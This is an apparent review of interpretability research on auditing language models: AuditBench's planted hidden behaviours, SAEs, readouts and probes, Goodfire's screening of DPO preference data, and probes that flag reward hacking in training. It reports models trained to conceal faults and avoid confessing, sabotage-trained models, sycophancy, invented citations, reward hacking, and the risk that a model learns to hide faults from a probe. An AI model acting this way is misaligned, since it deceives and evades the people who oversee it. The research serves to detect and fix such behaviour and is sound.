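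The readout had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the faulty model and so already had some knowledge of the made-up documents. This doesn't make the test unrealistic, since a developer would also start from a copy of the production model. The results also depended on the choice of layer, as readouts from a later layer did not mention reward models. The researchers had also extended the earlier grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, which was reasonable but makes the win rates hard to compare with the earlier ones.

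Data search was again hard to beat. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often found the documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the readout added nothing. Agents that could also search the post-training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from post-training and looked mainly there, and the readout did help them. This suggests that readouts are most useful when investigators can't search the relevant data or don't think to look in the right part of it. Outside auditors will often lack access to the data, while a laboratory's own engineers are more likely to look in the wrong part.

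### AuditBench

These results all come from one planted fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour, making 56 in all. All the models in the main experiment are based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from made-up documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. They report that models trained with the stronger method confessed on only about 1–2% of test prompts.

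The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could always chat with the model. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers tried chat alone and 12 additional tools. They ran 16 investigations per model for each, more than 11,600 in total. The table gives overall success rates for chat alone and several of the tools.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
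|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's reply. These methods beat ordinary chat only when a helper model generated a batch of 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results.

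Five of the tools used the model's internals: SAE features, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts activations at a middle layer into guesses about the next token. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, agents with these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on average than agents with chat alone.

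These averages include some large gains. One of the models with the weaker training had learned from documents to express scepticism about AI regulation. Agents identified this in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone, 8 with SAE features and 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with generated prompts for prefilling or text completion. None of the internal tools helped agents find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Agents that used user sampling with generated prompts found it in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations on the models with weaker training, because the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

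### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined each tool's output without involving the agent, and found that tools which provided good evidence did not always improve the agent's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several reasons for it. Sometimes the agent ignored the tool. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered text completion without generated prompts, the agent never used it. Some tools also produced misleading output. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

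Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from evidence. Some models wrote code that passed only the tests they were given, without solving the problem. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive-programming problems, a useful clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the fault.

As a hypothetical example, if a tool produces a useful clue in 80% of cases, the agent looks at the clue half the time, and it then draws the right conclusion half the time, the tool leads to success in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of cases. If noise in the tool's output also makes the agent fail in some cases where it would have succeeded by chatting, the overall effect can be negative. A more capable agent might do better, and Haiku 4.5 was not Anthropic's strongest model even when the study came out. People could have similar difficulties with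 a list of 50 features, but AuditBench didn't test people.

AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms. Every model has a planted fault, and wrong guesses aren't penalized as long as one of the ten is right. But a developer needs to know when a model is sound. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so they were fairly easy to catch.

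### Detecting a known concept and discovering an unknown one

Investigators in these games have to discover something without knowing in advance what it is. A developer who already knows what to look for has an easier problem, which a simple probe may solve.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well SAEs and ordinary probes detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, which included new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful. They expected SAEs to do better on this unfamiliar material, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

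They measured performance using AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A linear probe on the model's activations scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe based on one SAE feature could not fit the training examples well. Probes based on about 20 features fit them well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

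Part of the problem is that an SAE loses information when it rebuilds activations. Linear probes trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. Harmful intent may also be too vague a concept for a few features to capture.

The SAE did lead to one useful discovery. While preparing the data, the researchers noticed that a feature for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences, which probably improved the linear probe too. They probably would not have thought to train a probe for question marks, so this is a fair example of how SAEs can help with debugging.

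Other methods can also find problems like this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to match the performance of SAEs at identifying misleading patterns and poor-quality data. For example, as Smith and colleagues note, Kantamneni's team looked at which pretraining passages scored highest on a linear probe. This still uses activations but doesn't require training an SAE.

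Later work has made SAEs look less reliable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data in which they knew all the true features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. This suggests that a feature browser could be missing many of a model's features.

Readouts have since become the main alternative for discovery. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let them draw on several layers and tokens at once and reduced their false claims. The improved versions did better on tests such as detecting that a hint had misled a model, but extended training made readouts worse on some of the auditing tests.

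Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a monitor can tell a true description from a false one. If the model that writes the descriptions and the model that reads them both swapped the meanings of "red" and "green", they would rebuild the activations just as well, but the text would mislead a person reading it. Denamganaï also tested whether readouts revealed that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but monitors that read the descriptions recovered little of it. For a known question with labelled examples, a probe therefore looks like a better choice than either readouts or SAEs.

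### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on a narrow behaviour tends to leave unusual content in its activations, so an investigator can look for concepts that are active but appear nowhere in the prompt. How researchers plant the fault also affects the result. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 medical models with planted biases. Black-box audits succeeded much more often on models that readily stated their bias (correlation 0.79).

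Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoided this problem by studying behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected responses and test possible causes by editing the prompts. For example, the parameter names "max" and "min" misled Google's open model Gemma 3 27B into reporting that a short program returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after Claude renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

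The researchers used these experiments to test interpretability tools. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Opus 4.8 answered either with the transcript alone or with help from SAE features, an activation oracle or readouts.

None of the tools helped. Across 1,294 predictions about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Other predictor models gave the same overall result. The tools' readouts usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the readouts explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review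 of the field, concludes, citing work by Karvonen and colleagues, that tools such as activation oracles do not yet clearly help AI investigators.

This is strong evidence against using these tools for faults that an engineer can reproduce by editing a prompt. A full investigation by Opus tested causes directly and cost about $1–2 in model fees. The evidence is weaker about the cases where internal tools are needed most, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour, because no simple edit can settle those. The researchers also excluded steering, because it is too close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict, and did not test attribution graphs.

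Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the published examples in which readouts had suggested a cause for something Opus 4.6 did. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without the suggested cause and asked for the five most likely explanations, repeating this ten times per model. For the wrong-language replies, Opus 4.1 listed the mismatched training pairs among its first three guesses all ten times, and Opus 4.5 did so six times. For the ignored calculator and the answer thrashing, both models listed the published explanation among their first three guesses every time.

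The descriptions came from people who already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. An engineer given a list of guesses would also still have to work out which one is right. Even so, the result weakens the argument that readouts are valuable because they suggest causes nobody would think of. In the Opus 4.6 cases, the readouts may mainly have helped researchers choose between explanations they could have got by asking a chatbot.

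Internal tools may be more useful when a model doesn't reliably explain itself. *Pando* (2026) tests this by training models to explain their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, black-box prompting did at least as well as every internal method. When they were false or missing, gradient-based attribution stood out. It uses the same basic idea as OpenAI's latent attribution.

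### When an explanation justifies a fix

An investigator who finds a plausible cause must still decide whether to act on it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose three criteria for an explanation in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. It should be falsifiable, meaning a test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning the same mechanism appears in repeated tests and on different inputs; and predictive, meaning it correctly describes what will happen in untested conditions. They regard the first two as necessary but not sufficient for action.

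They illustrate this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine "el". Suppose a neuron causes this choice, but all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might track the profession, which would be a bias, or whether the person is male, which would be correct. Both explanations fit the training data but make different predictions about a female doctor or a male nurse, so an engineer should test those cases before changing anything. Suppressing a neuron that tracks men would damage correct translations and leave the bias in place.

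Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these three criteria, and none meets them all. The concept bottlenecks in the table below are models built to reach their answers through concepts that experts have labelled.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
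| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These are broad judgements about whole families, and an individual finding can do better or worse. Lee and colleagues worry that changing one SAE feature may affect several behaviours, that the same change may work on only some inputs, and that several features may seem to cause the same fault. OpenAI's "provocative" feature may be an example of the first problem. It influenced two different faults, so suppressing it might change much more than the fault an engineer was trying to fix.

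By these criteria, the explanation for Opus 4.6's Russian replies is a good one to act on, because retraining without the mismatched pairs could prove it wrong. How sure an engineer needs to be also depends on the fix. Deleting some badly translated examples does little harm even if they were not the cause, but suppressing a feature in a released model could damage behaviour that nobody tested.

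## Experiments on finding faults in training data

The best way to check whether some training examples caused a fault is to retrain the model without them. Anthropic has not reported doing this for the Russian replies, but researchers have done it with open models whose training data anyone can download. Some have also tried to use a model's features to predict a dataset's effects before anyone trains on it.

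The most detailed study is Goodfire's *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, June 2026). It analysed Dolci, a public dataset that includes about 260,000 preference pairs. Ai2, a non-profit institute, built Dolci for its Olmo 3 language models and used the pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage that makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The pairs show which response is better, but not why. If the preferred responses are usually more accurate and also contain more emojis, the model may learn both habits.

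### Predicting what the data will teach

Bhalla and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on Dolci's worked examples. They then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on its activations, and ran both responses from every preference pair through the model. The rest of the analysis has five steps:

1. Group the features. A single SAE feature is often narrower than the behaviour of interest, so the researchers put features that tend to be active on the same texts into 814 groups.
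2. Group the pairs by topic. Pairs go together if their responses activate similar features, no matter which of the two responses does so. There are 512 topics, typically with about 400 pairs each.
3. Score each pair. For a given feature group, the score is the share of its features that are active in the preferred response minus the share active in the rejected one. A feature counts as active if it responds to more than 1% of the tokens.
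4. Compare topics. The researchers subtract the average score of all other pairs from the average score within the topic.
5. Check and rank. They split the data into two halves, repeat the comparison in each, and keep only the differences that point the same way in both. The ranking uses the smaller of the two differences.

Grouping the pairs without regard to which response won avoids circularity, since groups built from the differences between winning and losing responses would be certain to show differences. Comparing a topic with the rest of the data corrects for patterns found across all topics. For example, preferred responses may be longer on every topic, and a longer response has more chances to activate any feature.

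Suppose, as an invented example, that a topic contains four pairs about crime fiction and a feature group for refusing contains four features.

| Pair | Refusal features active in preferred response | Active in rejected response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | −0.25 |

The average score is −0.5. If the average for all other pairs is −0.1, the difference is −0.4, so the labels favour compliance more strongly here than in the rest of the dataset. For the check, pairs 1 and 3 average −0.625, and pairs 2 and 4 average −0.375. If the other pairs average −0.1 in both halves, the differences are −0.525 and −0.275. Both are negative, so the result stays on the list with a ranking score of 0.275. The result suggests that DPO will make the model refuse fewer requests for crime fiction.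 Real results use more data, because the default settings exclude topics with fewer than 25 pairs and feature groups with fewer than ten features.

GPT-5-mini writes a label for each group, and the user browses the ranked list and reads the examples. Goodfire has put a version of this browser online for Dolci. In its notes, Goodfire advises using the significance scores only for ranking, because the pairs are not independent of one another.

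A second version of the analysis selects the prompts that most strongly activate a group of features, then looks for what sets the preferred responses to those prompts apart. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing harmless requests for advice. An average over the whole dataset would mix the two kinds of refusal.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained the model with DPO and measured how much each feature group's activity changed in its responses. The version that starts from response features predicted these changes with an R² of 0.9, meaning it accounted for 90% of the variation between groups. The version that starts from prompts reached 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues expected it to do worse because many of its prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data and may have little effect on the model.

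The R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it covers only concepts that the SAE captured, because the prediction and the outcome both rely on the SAE's features. The test prompts also came from Dolci. And since DPO trains a model to make its responses more like the preferred ones, even a crude predictor should do fairly well. It would be useful to compare the method with a simple count of words and formatting marks in the two sets of responses, but Bhalla and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

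### Changing what the model learns

The proposed fixes follow from a standard result about training with rewards. Suppose a developer wants a model to earn a high reward r without moving too far from its old behaviour, and β sets the penalty for moving away. The best new policy (a model's probabilities for its possible responses) is then the old one, reweighted:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

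Here x is the prompt, y is a response, π₀ is the old policy and π\* is the new one. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the old model gives a plain answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time. The plain answer has a reward of 0, the flattering one has a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The weights are exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) ≈ 7.4, so the reweighted values are 0.8 and about 1.48. After rescaling, the new model gives the flattering answer about 65% of the time.

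Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of separate terms for concepts such as accuracy, safety and flattery. In that case a developer can cancel one term and leave the others alone, which the researchers call explaining the concept away. They compare four ways of doing it:

- Data filtering removes the pairs, or the individual tokens, in which the unwanted concept accounts for the preference.
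- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "Use emoji liberally". The model can then attribute the emojis to the instruction instead of learning to use them everywhere. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.
- Steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training. Responses containing the concept are then already likely, so training has less reason to strengthen it.
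- Reward shaping changes the reward itself, to r′ = r − λs. The score s measures how strongly a response expresses the concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. The score can come from a probe, a steering direction or an SAE feature.

In the flattery example, let s be 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the plain one. With λ = 1, both answers get a reward of 0 and the model returns to its original 20% rate of flattery. With λ = 1.5, the flattering answer gets −0.5 and the rate falls to about 8%. Reward shaping can therefore reduce a behavior below its original rate, whereas filtering can only remove the data that teaches it.

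The researchers tested the four fixes by planting faults in Llama-3.1-8B. They altered about 5% of Dolci to teach the model one of five habits: mentioning goblins, being relentlessly cheerful, avoiding conflict, writing very formally or sounding overconfident. They rewrote 87,000 worked examples and created 13,680 new preference pairs for each habit. The model trained to mention goblins did so in about half of its answers to a set of benchmark questions. All four fixes reduced the planted habits, usually by a lot, but removing individual tokens worked less well for habits that run through a whole response.

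This is good evidence that the fixes work on a known fault, but weaker evidence that the tools can find one, because the researchers built a direction for each habit from examples they had written to show it. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary for a wider audience, Goodfire says its pipeline also identified the goblins, though a search for unusually common words would probably have found them too.

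### Weaker refusals in Olmo

The pipeline's most useful finding was groups of pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request and the rejected response refused. Many of the requests were disguised as fiction. In one pair, the preferred response went along with a prompt that set up a fictional world without ethics, cast the model as a rogue AI and asked it to find a dealer who could supply a substance in discreet packaging.

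DPO weakened refusals in other models as well as Llama. The table shows the harmful response rate on a set of safety benchmarks, followed by the share of harmless requests that the model answered. The 70-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, was trained on a different set of pairs, also from Ai2.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
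| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised average accuracy on reasoning and maths tasks by 3 to 12 percentage points. With filtering or reward shaping, accuracy stayed within about a point of that level. Goodfire calls the result a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on another. That is fair for safety and accuracy, but not when responses to harmless requests are included, because with reward shaping three of the four models answered fewer of those requests than before DPO.

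Filtering looks like the better trade-off for most products. It reduced harmful responses to the pre-DPO level or lower, and every model still answered more harmless requests than it had before DPO. The results for both methods are slightly inflated because the researchers tried several settings on the two smaller models and reported the best.

The researchers built the filter from a single refusal direction instead of SAE features. They computed this direction by subtracting average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. They then dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response scored highest on refusal relative to the preferred one. As at Google DeepMind, a simpler tool than an SAE was enough once the researchers knew which concept to look for.

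The other two fixes were less dependable. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement in refusals, so the researchers dropped it from this test. Steering partly backfired. To strengthen a habit by steering, a developer steers against it during training, so the model has to learn it more strongly to compensate. The researchers steered away from refusal on the preferred responses, but the refusal direction had less effect on the model afterwards. They suspect the model learned to get around the intervention during training. Steering on the rejected responses instead worked better, cutting Tulu's harmful response rate to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for the original approach.

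Pushing a model hard in one direction can also make it less accurate. When the researchers used reward shaping to make Llama more playful, the strongest setting lowered its average accuracy by 10.7 points, and its score on a set of logic puzzles fell from 25.5% to almost zero. When they rewarded a poetic style only in creative writing, which made up about 2.4% of the pairs, average accuracy stayed within a point of its usual level.

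### Fart fishing and other narrow habits

Refusals are an obvious behavior to test, but the pipeline also found a less obvious problem in a group of fan-fiction prompts. In these prompts, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. Goodfire calls this "fart fishing". The preferred responses described the scene in detail, while the rejected ones were polite refusals. After DPO, Llama wrote such stories more enthusiastically.

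The way Ai2 built the dataset may explain these odd labels. According to slides in RLHF Book's *From research to practice*, one recipe behind Olmo 3's preference data takes the preferred response from a larger model and the rejected response from a smaller one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. If the smaller model refuses a request and the larger one complies, this recipe labels the refusal as rejected, whatever the request was.

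The pipeline found three other narrow habits that DPO had taught the model: inventing links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics, praising users for nonsensical physics questions, and recognising which benchmark a description referred to. Ordinary testing would miss the praise, because scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed. The researchers tried to prevent all four habits by changing the data or the reward. The table shows their best result for each habit, measured on 100 test prompts.

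| Habit | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish stories (average content score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Invented links (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsense physics (score from 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Naming the benchmark (share of prompts) | 8% | 25% | 23% |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it undid about 15% of the damage. It came from using a text search to remove 9,732 pairs whose preferred response contained a link. For the fish stories, removing pairs with flatulence words in the prompt did slightly better than removing the group that the pipeline had found.

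Removing that whole group left the score at 3.91, about the same as with ordinary DPO, so the pairs Goodfire found can't be the only cause of the habit. The researchers later found a much larger group of similar stories among Olmo's worked examples, which the model learns from before DPO. They suggest that DPO amplified a habit the model already had, perhaps through other pairs that rewarded fan fiction in general.

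The formatting experiments had a related problem, in that trying to suppress one habit, such as bold text, often made the model use fewer tables and emojis too. Fixes based on SAE features had fewer of these side effects but also removed less of the formatting. Cancelling one term of a reward avoids side effects only if the concept is independent of the others, and concepts like playful formatting or flattery about physics clearly aren't.

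There is also evidence that many habits don't come from a small set of examples. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes experiments on Olmo 3 7B with a 1% sample of its worked examples. Many broad behaviours came back even when the model was trained only on coding or only on reasoning examples. The researchers' best guess is that almost any such data makes the model behave like an assistant, and that this brings back the other habits too. The main exception was refusal, where filtering worked much better. These results fit Goodfire's, although the experiments used worked examples rather than preference pairs.

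### Tracing a known fault to its examples

Goodfire's pipeline predicts a model's behaviour from its training data. Developers often need to work in the other direction, from a model that already misbehaves to the data that might explain why. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) treats these as separate tasks. The second, usually called data attribution, has a longer history.

The traditional approach uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a particular output. In a simple approximation:

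influence of example d on output t ≈ ∇L(d) · ∇L(t)

L is the model's prediction error, and its gradient ∇L describes how the error changes with each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on d also makes output t more likely. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers using influence functions to find which kinds of documents taught Olmo to reason about people's beliefs and emotions. The method applies to any output, but it needs a gradient for every training example, which takes a lot of computation.

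Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are an alternative for character traits that takes less compute. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one demanding a trait such as flattery and the other demanding its opposite. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction, and a second model checks that the answers show the trait or lack it. Subtracting the average activations for answers that lack the trait from the average for answers that show it gives a direction for the trait. Bhalla and colleagues repeated this method with five pairs of instructions and 240 questions, which makes 2,400 answers per trait. A developer can then measure how far each training example points along the trait's direction and inspect the highest-scoring examples. This works before training, but only for traits that somebody has thought to name.

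In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri extended the idea to any behaviour that changed during DPO. They studied a fault that arose by itself in Olmo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests before DPO but complied afterwards if they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 such prompts, subtracted the activations of the old response from those of the new one, and averaged the results into a single direction. They did the same subtraction for the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions matched. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request.

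They then retrained the model without the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs, which reduced harmful responses by 63% on 120 new prompts without worsening results on tests of maths, instruction following or needless refusal. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead, so that the refusal became the preferred response, reduced harmful responses by 78% but slightly hurt maths. The probe also helped identify which of the 20 language models that wrote the responses contributed most to the harmful behaviour. Removing the responses of the worst four reduced that behaviour by 84%.

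This is the clearest published case in which an internal tool traced a natural fault to training data and a repair confirmed the cause. But the probe needed a model that already had the fault, so it could not have prevented the first bad training run.

### Compared with a language model that reads the data

Xiao and Aranguri also asked GPT-5-mini to rate how toxic each response was, and ranked the pairs by the difference in rating between the preferred and rejected responses. The probe did better than both this ranking and one based on gradients with 30,000 pairs removed, but worse than both with the smallest number removed.

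| Method | Cost of ranking all 378,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| Probe | About $30 (12 H100-hours) |
| Gradient-based attribution | About $320 (128 H100-hours) |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | About $500 |

The figure for the probe excludes the cost of building it. To find their 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 candidates. For each one, they generated 100 responses with the formatting instruction and 100 without it from each of two versions of the model, then had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million responses. Ranking the training data with the same judge involved about 756,000 responses, so building the probe may well have cost more than using the judge. A developer could probably manage with fewer candidates, and could reuse the probe on later datasets.

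The judge also rated only toxicity, and adding a term for instruction following did not help. A stronger model that knew about the fault and compared both responses might do better. The result shows that a probe can beat one simple use of a language model. A cost of $500 is low enough that a developer could run both.

No such comparison exists for discovering unknown faults. Goodfire argues that its pipeline has an advantage because using a language model to read the data gives only a guess at what another model will learn, while features measure it directly. That is plausible for subtle patterns spread over thousands of pairs, but the fish stories are obvious to anyone who reads them. Goodfire's pipeline also relies on a language model to read sample prompts and label the groups. A fair test would group the pairs with ordinary text-similarity software, use a language model to identify what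 the labels reward in each group, and count how many of the same faults this method found.

SAEs may not be necessary for prediction either. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted how DPO would change the values of Olmo 3 7B, using only directions for the values and the activation differences between the two responses in each pair. Their predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one. Goodfire's prompt-based version had an R² of 0.58, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76. The two studies predicted different things, but the simpler method does not look obviously worse. Sun, Conmy and Engels also found that safety-related values strengthened while the model learned from worked examples and weakened during DPO, which supports Goodfire's finding about refusals.

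The method in *From Data to Behavior* adds the average activations of a candidate dataset to those of a model that hasn't been trained on it, then looks for changes in the model's answers. It requires even less machinery, but somebody has to ask the right question. *Where do LLM values come from* points out that a bias towards a particular animal shows up when the researcher asks about favourite animals. SAEs have an advantage here because they can reveal topics that nobody had in mind. They can also help to forecast ordinary performance. Zhang et al. (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, used SAE features to predict how training on one subject would affect a model's performance on others, with correlations above 0.7.

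### Open data and closed laboratories

For these experiments, researchers had to read individual preference pairs, restart training from the checkpoint before DPO, and follow the original recipe closely enough to compare the results. Ai2 (2026) publishes the data, checkpoints and recipe for Olmo, along with the benchmark suite that Goodfire used to measure capability. Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers, told Ai2 that because the process was reproducible, "we didn’t have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. Ai2 has an interest in promoting open models, but the fish stories support its argument, because Goodfire discovered that its own explanation was incomplete only because it could remove the pairs, retrain the model and then search the earlier training data.

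A closed laboratory has the same materials for its own models, so it could do all this internally. The SAE needed only 750 million tokens, which is little for a large developer, and Anthropic had already trained an SAE on a checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5. No large laboratory has published a comparable screening of its own preference data, and it would have little reason to, since the results would reveal the data's contents and faults. Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI might produce a public example.

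The method would suit some laboratories' training better than others'. Goodfire tested it mainly on a fixed set of preference pairs, in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses during training, so there is no complete dataset to inspect beforehand. Goodfire plans to extend the method to this kind of training and is building it into its platform, Silico. Retraining a model with 8 billion parameters also takes much less computation than retraining a frontier model, so a large laboratory would probably test a suspected cause on a small model first. It would then have to hope that the same examples had affected the large model in the same way.

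## Reading a model's internal signals during a training run

Reinforcement learning has no complete dataset to screen in advance, so a developer has to monitor the run itself. Probes suit this job because they use so little compute that they can score every attempt. Using a probe's score to alert an engineer that something has gone wrong is fairly uncontroversial. Making the score part of the reward is much more disputed, because a model rewarded when the probe detects no fault may learn to hide faults from the probe instead of eliminating them.

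### Alerts about reward hacking

In September 2026, Goodfire reported reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three large open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. Its examples of reward hacking include recognising a test, reasoning about hidden checks, and copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem. Copying is cheating by most standards, but a model can reason about hidden checks and still do the work honestly, so a stricter definition would probably give lower rates.

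The researchers built a detector by computing a direction from simple artificial coding examples with and without cheating. They looked for internet text that strongly activated it. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only in speed tests, and another was about an image-translation program that hid information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the coding examples, which suggests that the direction tracks gaming a measure in general.

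Goodfire says the probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cheating that language models miss when they read the written reasoning. It also argues that having a second language model judge every attempt would be slow and prohibitively expensive.

As with Google's probes for cyberattacks, many alerts will be false if cheating is rare. Suppose 1% of episodes (complete attempts at a task) involve cheating, and a probe catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. In 10,000 episodes, it raises 90 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 48% of its alerts are correct. If half the episodes involve cheating, as at the low end of Goodfire's range, the same probe raises 4,500 correct alerts and 50 false ones. About 99% of its alerts are then correct, but 4,550 transcripts are too many for people to read.

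Counting alerts by task helps in both situations. In 200 attempts at a sound task with 1% cheating, this probe would raise about four alerts. If a faulty grader allowed cheating in 60% of the attempts, the probe would raise about 109. An engineer could easily identify the faulty task from these counts, even though about half of the alerts on the sound task are wrong. Goodfire suggests a similar use, finding broken or impossible tasks and repairing them before training further. It also suggests pausing a run while a hack is in progress.

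OpenAI has already done this kind of repair with a black-box method. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to read a newer model's reasoning and actions, but not its activations, during training. The newer model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments. Staff noticed each one and patched the bugs that allowed it, and the rate of cheating fell sharply both times.

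OpenAI's monitor was far more effective when it could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, so probes would have a clearer advantage over it if models wrote down less of their reasoning. Probes add little when a program visibly overwrites its own tests, because a simple code check can find that.

A probe also has to keep working as the model changes. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested this with a monitor that summarises how a model's activations develop over a response. Qu prepared the monitor on an early checkpoint of a coding model, without any model-generated examples of reward hacking. After reinforcement learning had made cheating more common, the unchanged monitor still detected it and located it within the response. A developer could therefore prepare a monitor before a fault becomes common, at least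 if someone has anticipated that kind of fault.

### A probe as part of the reward

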